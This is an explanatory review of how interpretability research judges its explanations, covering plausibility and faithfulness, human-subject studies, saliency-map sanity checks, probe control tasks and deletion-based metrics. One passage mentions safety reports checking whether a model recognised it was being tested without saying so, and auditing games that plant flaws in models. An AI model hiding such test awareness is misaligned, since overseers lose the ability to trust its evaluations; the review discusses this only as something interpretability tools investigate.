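# How interpretability research has chosen and revised its own criteria of success

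## Why success is hard to define in interpretability research

Interpretability is research that explains a trained AI model's behaviour or internal workings in terms people can understand. Developers of modern AI systems choose a training procedure and data, and training then sets millions or billions of numerical weights. Interpretability is needed because nobody writes the resulting program. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms behind what their systems can do.

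An explanation of a model is a claim about it, such as why it produced a particular output ("the program refused this loan because of the applicant's postcode") or what one of its components does ("this part of the network detects curves"). Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to find the internal computations that cause a model's behaviour. The name also refers to the research community that grew around this aim.

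Several tools recur throughout this report. A saliency map marks which parts of an input mattered most to the output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change what the model does.

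### The missing answer key

A classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and cats is easy to grade. Someone labels a few thousand photographs, and the classifier's score is the share it labels the same way. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that most common measures of performance need only the predictions and the ground truth, meaning the known correct answers. An explanation of the classifier's decision is harder to grade. If a saliency map marks a dog's ears as the reason for the label "dog", grading the map requires knowing what the classifier relied on, which is what the map was supposed to reveal.

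An explanation of a model's prediction can easily be checked against facts about the world when it should be checked against the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that determine the correct label from the features that drive the model's prediction, which may rest on a spurious pattern. Lipton describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because in the past those patients had received more aggressive treatment. "Asthma lowers the risk" correctly describes that model, even though it is dangerous as medical advice, and a doctor who marked it wrong would be judging the medical claim instead of the explanation.

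Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network, which makes many of the field's experiments possible. But a list of a billion numbers doesn't explain the network to anyone, and there is no agreed way to decide whether a short sentence summarizes it fairly. Researchers also can't pay people to label which summaries are fair. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who understood the model well enough to judge an interpretation wouldn't need one.

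Researchers do know some of the answers in advance when they build or alter a model themselves. A researcher who sets the weights of a toy network by hand knows how it works, and one who trains a fault into a model knows at least that the fault is there. But a method that passes tests on such models may not be reliable elsewhere, and interpretability tools are most needed where no other method can check the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) illustrate this need in *Would this change your answer?* with Anthropic's safety reports, which use such tools to investigate whether a model recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it. A visibly bad explanation does little harm, but Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that a false but convincing one leads to unsupported confidence in the model.

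### A neuron that seems to detect dogs

Without an answer key, researchers can still collect evidence, but they have disagreed about how much is enough. One example is a neuron, a small computing unit in a network, that seems to detect dogs. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about image-recognition networks, Olah asked whether one such neuron, numbered 4b:409, was a dog head detector.

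The loosest standard is that a claim looks right. For example, a neuron might be said to detect dog heads because the photographs that make it fire most strongly show dog heads. Olah noted that the same photographs would fit a neuron that detects snouts, or one that detects a fur texture found only on heads. To choose between these explanations, his team generated an image, adjusting it step by step to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result showed a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which favours "dog head" over either alternative.

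This still leaves open what else the neuron responds to. In the same network, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which had nothing in common that they could see. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents a system that labels neurons automatically, but its label for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes missed the cupcakes. The choice of examples matters too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that a neuron in BERT, a language model, seemed to stand for one simple concept when the researchers searched one collection of sentences and a different concept when they searched another.

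Under a stricter standard, an explanation must predict activations on inputs nobody has looked at yet. If "dog heads" is right, the neuron should fire on new pictures of dog heads and on nothing else. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this test to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a smaller language model. They sampled 300 descriptions from the 0.6% that GPT-4 had scored highest. On average, only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the description.

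The original scores had been high because the scoring used ten text samples per neuron, five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. A neuron that fires only on "2000", for example, might be described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but it would almost always get a perfect score because "2001" would hardly ever appear in five random samples.

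Even good predictions would show only that the neuron's activity correlates with the presence of dogs. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses, and researchers have to intervene in the network to test for use. The simplest way is to remove the neuron (ablation) and see what changes. Olah reported that without its detector for right-facing heads and necks, a network misclassified animals that faced right.

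*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that a unit's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to how much its removal hurt the network. In one set of image classifiers, the correlation between the two was −0.43. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) countered that some units do matter for the accuracy of particular classes, even where their effect on overall accuracy is small. Whether a neuron selective for dogs counts as important can therefore depend on whether one measures errors on dogs or on all classes. A review of such experiments in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also mentions cases where removing a unit selective for one class damaged the recognition of a different class. It would be hard to justify calling a unit a "dog neuron" if removing it mainly impaired the recognition of cats.

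The most practical standard is that the finding helps fix a fault. It would meet this standard if, for example, the classifier kept labelling wolves as dogs and engineers could correct the error by turning the neuron down, without breaking anything else. In a real case, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* used automatic labels to find neurons that responded to written text in images. The text happened to correlate with certain classes, and deleting those neurons made the classifier more robust. Sharkey and colleagues would also require the method to beat a baseline, meaning a simpler way of getting the same result (here, perhaps retraining on more pictures of wolves). They add that fair comparisons, on tasks the researchers did not choose to suit the method, are still relatively uncommon.

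These standards get more demanding, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting the ones before it. Turning down the neuron that responds to both dogs and cupcakes might well correct the wolf error even though the description "dogs" is half wrong, and nobody would notice the mistake until the classifier was given images of cupcakes. An accurate description, meanwhile, may not fix any errors. *Curve Detectors*, an article from the same project as *Zoom In*, addresses part of the confusion by splitting "this neuron detects X" into separate claims that each need their own evidence. For a dog neuron, the claims would be that dogs themselves activate it, rather than something that accompanies them; that it responds to many kinds of dogs; and that it has no second function.

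### Plausible and faithful explanations

An interpretation can look right without being right. The standard terms for these two qualities are plausibility and faithfulness. The usual reference is Jacovi and Goldberg, who define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

An explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to how the model reached its decision, and the reverse is also possible. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. For such a model, a saliency map that marked scales and fins would be plausible but unfaithful. If the map marked the fingers, it would be faithful, but most people would at first think the saliency method had broken. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a plausible but unfaithful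 explanation comes from a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations from examples written by people. The component learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training ties the text to how the model reached its decision.

They consider it dangerous to confuse an explanation's persuasiveness with its faithfulness to the model. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is unfaithful, its persuasiveness makes matters worse.

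Usefulness is different again. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions as a result. Yet every highlight is false by design. They conclude that neither people's opinion of an explanation nor people's success in using it should count as evidence of faithfulness. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. (Their analysis of the tests that are supposed to measure it belongs with those tests, in a later section.)

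### Several aims, and three levels of evaluation

Part of the difficulty predates these definitions. In 2016, Lipton argued that "interpretability" did not refer to a single concept. He reviewed the literature and found that researchers wanted it for different purposes: trust, discovering causes in the world, confidence that a model would transfer to new conditions, giving human decision-makers useful information, and fairness. He thought these purposes all reflected a mismatch between what a model's training optimises and what people want from it in use. For example, a hiring program should be productive, ethical and legal, but only productivity is easy to quantify.

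These aims call for different tests. If trust just means confidence that a model performs well, accuracy figures are enough and no explanation is needed. If the aim is to inform a doctor, a display of similar past cases may be very useful even if it reveals nothing about the model's inner workings, but the same display could be worthless for assessing fairness. Lipton therefore demanded that anyone who claims interpretability state a definition of it, and that anyone who offers explanations after the fact name an objective and show that the explanations meet it. Eight years later, Madsen and colleagues still found no agreed definition.

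Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned to the question of evidence. Much of the existing evaluation, they wrote, relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and researchers measure whether the diagnoses improve, ideally against the help that another person's explanation would give.
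- Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a proxy, a measurable stand-in for quality such as how few features a model uses.

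Proxies are much easier to use than experiments on people, which take time, money and often the approval of an ethics board. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that a proxy is most appropriate once somebody has validated it, for instance in experiments with people. A researcher who reports that a new model is sparser than other models is assuming that someone has already shown sparser models to be easier to understand. But Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed that proxies may be appropriate when a method is "not yet mature", an exception that covers many methods in a young field.

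Their scheme also ranks the performance of real users highest, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg rule it out as evidence of faithfulness. I don't consider this a contradiction, since helping a doctor and describing a model correctly are different achievements, but a method can succeed at one and fail at the other.

### How the standards shifted

The dates below show roughly when stricter standards appeared, but the older standards remained in use. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that researchers still widely inferred a component's meaning from the examples that activate it most strongly, and complained that they commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions.

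- 2016–2017: Lipton asks researchers to say what they mean by interpretability, and Doshi-Velez and Kim ask them to match their evaluation to their claims.
- 2018: Tests that disturb the model or its input gain ground, and some popular saliency methods turn out to produce maps that depend on neither the model nor the data.
- 2020: Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls for claims that an experiment could refute, and *Zoom In* proposes to treat networks as a natural scientist treats organisms, predicting what an edit to the weights will do.
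- 2021–2023: "Interpretability illusions" weaken the case for judging by examples, and more studies intervene on a model's internal parts.
- 2023–2024: Sparse autoencoders spread, and with them numerical scores for comparing one with another.
- 2025: Sharkey and colleagues place competition with baselines at the top of their list of standards. Auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it, become a prominent test.
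- 2026: Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, train 720 models on hidden decision rules so that there is a known answer to recover. Karvonen and colleagues take three kinds of tool that had helped in auditing games and try them on behaviour that nobody had planted. None helped an AI agent predict the model's behaviour better than it could from the transcript alone.

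## Human judgement: explanations people find convincing and explanations people can use

When researchers have no known correct explanation to compare against, they can use human judgement in three ways. They can show people an explanation and ask whether it seems good. They can collect the reasons people themselves would give and measure how much the explanation overlaps with those reasons. Or they can give people a task and test whether the explanation helps. The first two methods measure plausibility, and the third measures usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept none of these as evidence of faithfulness, but most explanations are intended for people, and some of the field's best-known results come from studying how people respond to them.

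### Asking people what they think

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The explanation consists of the words or image regions with the largest weights.

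"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether LIME's explanations help people recognise a bad model. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it labelled almost anything in front of snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but one husky in snow was labelled a wolf and one wolf without snow was labelled a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

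Ribeiro and colleagues had built the fault in, so they knew that "snow" was the right answer, and the rise from 12 to 25 is evidence of better understanding. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because explanations that made people suspicious of every classifier would have had the same effect. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway.

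Anthropic researchers later used human opinion to compare two designs of language model. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, like the neuron for cat faces and car fronts in the previous section. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the function that computes the neurons' outputs so that strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. They hoped this would make more neurons each respond to a single concept.

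Members of the team rated 660 neurons from models with between 1 and 64 layers, without knowing which design each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 pieces of text on which it fired strongly. They marked it interpretable if one rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The new design raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, and from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

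The ratings were blind, so favouritism towards the new design can't explain the difference. But the raters applied different standards. One accepted only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%, apparently because the first was less willing to ignore weak firings.

Elhage and colleagues found evidence that their design shrinks some features to small activations, which a later step in the network scales up again. Those features still influence the output, but they rarely appear among the strongest firings, so the raters would have missed them. In a note added after publication, the team said they had become "more pessimistic about this metric". They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially when designers optimise for clear patterns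 among the strongest firings. In later work they looked at examples from the full range of activations.

### When a clear pattern misleads

Even a pattern among a neuron's strongest activations can be an artefact of the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to change meaning from one dataset to another. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. The most activating sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

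To see how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were drawn at random or scored highest on some measure. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, 14% of the random sets, and 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The gap between the neuron sets and the random sets is therefore weak evidence that the neurons carry meaning, since random directions produced patterns about as often.

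The annotators were responding to real similarities among the sentences in each set. BERT represents similar sentences by similar activations, so the ten sentences that lie furthest along almost any direction tend to be close neighbours. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, so it supplies a different group of neighbours. Across four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They did find some directions along which a word became steadily more or less common in several collections, so the result doesn't show that every neuron is meaningless. But if people can name a pattern for a random direction as often as for a neuron, naming one is weak evidence about the neuron.

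The illusion would presumably inflate the figures for both designs, so it is less of a problem for the comparison by Elhage and colleagues. But 60% may still overstate the share of neurons that stand for a single concept.

### Measuring overlap with human reasons

Collecting opinions is slow, and every new explanation needs new ones. A cheaper approach is to ask people for their own reasons once and reuse the answers. Annotators outline the region of a photograph that shows the object, or underline the words that make a film review positive. A program then compares their marks with whatever the explanation highlights. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, describe the usual scores ("XAI" stands for explainable AI):

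- Intersection over union divides the number of features that both the person and the explanation marked by the number that at least one of them marked. If an annotator underlines four words and a saliency map highlights five, with three in common, the score is 3/6, or 0.5.
- The pointing game checks whether the most strongly highlighted point falls inside the region a person marked, and reports how often this happens over many images.
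- Correlation compares graded scores, so that an explanation does well if it gives high weight to the features that people consider most important.

In all of these scores, the human answer counts as correct, so an accurate saliency map for the classifier that relied on snow would score close to zero. The scores are therefore most misleading when a model has learned something its developers didn't intend, which is when developers most need an explanation.

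### Giving people a task

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could use LIME's explanations. They trained two classifiers to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, one on the raw posts, which contained accidental clues such as the names of frequent writers, and the other on a version with many of those clues removed. The first classifier was more accurate on further posts from the same source (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of websites about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

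Crowd workers, 100 for each variant of the test, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. They were good at picking the better classifier, even though it scored lower on the usual accuracy measure. Other workers saw explanations of the worse classifier and deleted words that seemed irrelevant to the subject. After three rounds, totalling just under 11 minutes of work, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites.

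These are practical successes that don't depend on what anyone thinks of the explanations, or on whether the explanations are accurate in detail. A worker who sees a writer's name on the list of important words will distrust the classifier, even if the weights on the other words are wrong.

### Predicting what the model will do

A more direct test of understanding is simulatability, a person's ability to predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output after a specified change to the input.

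People can do well on this test without understanding the model. LIME's explanations include the probability the model assigns to its answer, so a person shown the explanation for the case they must predict can read the answer from it. People can also do well by giving the true answer if the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore never showed an explanation of the case to be predicted, and they chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. They had each person make predictions first without explanations and then with them, and measured success by the difference in accuracy.

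Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates and collected 2,166 predictions about two classifiers, one that judged film reviews and one that guessed from personal records whether somebody earned more than $50,000. They compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, short rules, similar past cases, a series of edits that would flip the prediction, and a combination of all four. Before seeing explanations, the students predicted the models' outputs correctly about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points either way. Similar past cases raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with an interval nearly as wide. No other effect was distinguishable from zero. The two positive results are not very secure, because the study made twenty comparisons and about one in twenty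 would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the explanations had no effect.

A reasonable explanation may not help people predict what a model will do. In one case, the model had judged a review positive, and the rule offered as an explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The students had to predict the model's judgement after "bittersweet" became "teary" and a few other words changed. The rule only covered reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave them no basis for a prediction.

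The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for the model's output. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve the students' predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that one extra rating point changed the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest link is therefore possible, but the result gives little support to judging explanations by asking people how good they are.

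### Where to look and what to look for

Larger experiments with images found that the benefit depends on the problem. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three problems after screening. Each person studied images along with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for new images without seeing any explanation. While studying, some people saw one of six kinds of saliency map, some saw no map, and a control group saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, which were unrelated to the classifier. The study by Ribeiro and colleagues had no such control.

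The first problem was a new version of the husky and wolf task. After three rounds of study, people without maps correctly predicted the biased classifier's output 63% of the time, compared with 84% for people who had studied with maps from Grad-CAM, the most useful method. People with irrelevant maps did no better than people with none. The earlier finding therefore held under stricter conditions, although maps from only three of the six methods were significantly better than no map. The type of map accounted for about 9% of the variation in people's scores.

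The second problem was to tell apart two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to distinguish. The effect was about half as large, and plain saliency maps, which had been among the least useful methods for huskies, were among the most useful. The third problem was to predict when a standard image classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped.

Colin and colleagues suspect that saliency maps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. A highlighted patch of snow is enough to reveal the rule "snow means wolf". But both kinds of fox have ears, and highlighting an ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to its length, shape or colour. Their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike supports this explanation.

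### A clear model can hide its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model also notice when it goes wrong. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were practically the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from the way the model was presented.

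As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output. They were no more likely to follow its predictions, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. This was true even in the first experiment, where they reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw only the eight-feature version's predictions.

The last apartment in the series had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The effect was small (the reported test statistic implies it explains about 1% of the variation in answers), but it appeared again in a second experiment with lower prices. It disappeared in a third, where people made their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the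 fourth, except among participants who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

The same presentation therefore did well on simulatability and badly on error detection. This matters because researchers often test simulatability instead of performance on real tasks, which is more expensive to test. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such substitutes poorly predicted success on the real task.

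The models in these experiments were image classifiers, small text and income classifiers, and a formula with at most eight terms. Whether people would gain more or less from explanations of current language models is an open question. Human-centred evaluation continues. For example, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) audits benchmarks for Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. The nearest recent counterpart to a simulatability test is the 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, which replaced the human participant with an AI agent and also had a negative result.

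### The case against plausibility, and a reply

Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods, partly because an explanation can be understandable without being plausible. Their example is a classifier that separates bees from flies. An explanation might show a heatmap over a flower, with a caption that names the flower as the reason for the answer "bee". Anyone can understand this explanation, but a search for plausible explanations would discard it because the flower is a bad reason.

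They also argue that plausibility carries no information about faithfulness, because once an explanation is fixed, its plausibility depends only on what people believe and its faithfulness only on how the model works. But if a model happens to use the same features as people, faithful explanations of it will tend to be plausible too, so the argument proves less than they suggest. Still, nobody can rely on this connection without already knowing how the model works.

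Their most practical argument concerns wrong predictions. People are more likely to accept an answer that comes with a convincing explanation. If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, people will accept both equally often, and Jin and colleagues prove that a person and an AI can't then do better together than the better of the two would do alone. For example, suppose that an AI is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and that the doctor accepts the AI's answer 70% of the time whether or not it is right. Their joint accuracy is a weighted average:

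0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%

More persuasive explanations would move this figure towards 90% but never past it. Suppose instead the explanations look worse when the AI is wrong, so that the doctor accepts 95% of its right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones. If the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently, their joint accuracy rises to about 95%. In earlier work on two kinds of medical image, the same group had found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions.

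On this view, plausibility is still useful as a warning sign. A good explanation method would produce odd-looking explanations when the model is wrong, and researchers could measure how reliably it does so. Jin and colleagues want the final test to be whether explanations are useful. If that were the only test, the system imagined by Jacovi and Goldberg would pass, because its false highlights still help people decide. Jin and colleagues avoid this by assuming from the start that the explanations are reasonably faithful, but some other test has to establish that.

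One reply is that an explanation nobody can understand or use, such as a complete list of the network's weights, fails at its purpose however faithful it is. Liao and colleagues add that whether an explanation is good depends on what the user wants to do. An engineer looking for a fault needs an accurate account, while somebody who has to make a quick decision may accept a shorter, less accurate one.

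This reply supports tests of use much more than ratings or overlap scores. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, agree that a correct explanation can be useless, but warn that an explanation can persuade people that they understand a model when they don't. They propose evaluating the method that generates the explanation mainly with computational tests, and the way it is presented with user studies.

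Colin and colleagues compared the usefulness of their six types of map with a common automatic faithfulness score, which measures how much the classifier's confidence drops when the pixels a map marks as important are removed. Some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful to people. Six methods are too few to establish a general rule, and the score may be a poor measure of faithfulness.

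## Tests that perturb the input or randomise the model

From about 2018, more researchers began to test explanations against the model instead of against people's opinions. They changed the model's weights or training labels and checked whether the explanation changed, or they changed the words an explanation highlighted and checked whether the model's output changed. These tests don't require human judges or a known correct explanation. But each one assumes something about how a correct explanation would behave, and researchers have argued over those assumptions ever since.

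### Randomising the model

A saliency map should show what a trained network relies on, so it ought to change when the network loses everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In the first test, they computed maps for a trained image classifier, then replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until no learned weights remained. After each step they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten zero might be labelled "seven". They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, although it performed no better than chance on new images, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a method gave the same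 explanation of a CT scan after somebody had reassigned all the diagnoses at random, it would explain nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis.

The methods they tested fell into three groups:

- **Passed:** The plain gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Grad-CAM, the method that helped people most in Colin and colleagues' husky experiment, marks broader regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Both produced clearly different maps once the weights were random.
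- **Failed:** Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, failed too.
- **Mixed:** Integrated Gradients and "gradient times input" both combine the gradient with the pixel values. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random.

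Adebayo and colleagues explain the failures by comparison with an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its output looked strikingly like the maps from Guided Backpropagation. When a classifier labels a picture "bird" and the map shows the bird's outline, a viewer will easily conclude that the classifier based its label on the bird.

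They also showed how edges can appear without any learning. In a small network with one layer of random filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky and changes at the edge of a wing. The reason is even simpler for gradient times input, because a picture multiplied by random numbers is often still recognisable. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* adds that people naturally notice edges, so these maps gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear" whether or not it was true. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), methods that failed the randomisation tests had done well on other measures.

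Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would pass, because its maps would never match. The test has become routine, and researchers sometimes read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. Low similarity shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight regions the model doesn't use.

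### Control tasks for probes

Probes have a related problem. A probe that predicts grammatical structure from a language model's activations with 97% accuracy may have found that structure in the activations or learned to compute it from its own training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task if the activations preserve the input.

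Their solution was to give the probe a second task that the language model can't have learned. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might always be number 17. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this, and the probe has to memorise the tags word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

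| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally good at the real task, but the larger one can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

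The control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when its new kind of probe scored 74% on the control task. That score would have made the probe the least selective in the study, although another comparison had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to a hidden assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random task.

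A good control has to test for the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers patch it in. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

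*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for safety, still presents control tasks as the standard comparison for probes. Researchers have also devised randomised controls for sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers. But even a highly selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

### Removing the highlighted words

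If a model relied on certain words, deleting them should make it less confident. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a standard pair of measures in *ERASER*. The benchmark contains seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being negative, and an explanation highlights a few words. Without those words, the probability falls to 0.3. With only those words, it is 0.8. Then:

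comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the highlighted words) = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(highlighted words alone) = 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Despite its name, a low sufficiency score is also good, because it means those words were nearly enough on their own. Either score can be negative if removing words makes the model more confident.

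Many methods give every word a score instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues tested the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. Since the results also depend on the model, they compared each method with random scores. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, against 0.06 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.09, against 0.33 for random scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions that the model answered badly, comprehensiveness was close to zero for every method.

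They called the measurement of faithfulness "an open question" and offered these two scores as a starting point. They also mentioned that the scores take little computation. A researcher needs only the model's predictions on a few shortened texts.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

A review with its adjectives missing, or a photograph with thousands of grey pixels, is unlike anything in the training data. The model may lose confidence because the evidence is gone or just because the input is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right on 76.7% of ordinary photographs, but on only 0.5% when they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information had survived,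 so most of the original fall happened because the pictures were unlike the first network's training data.

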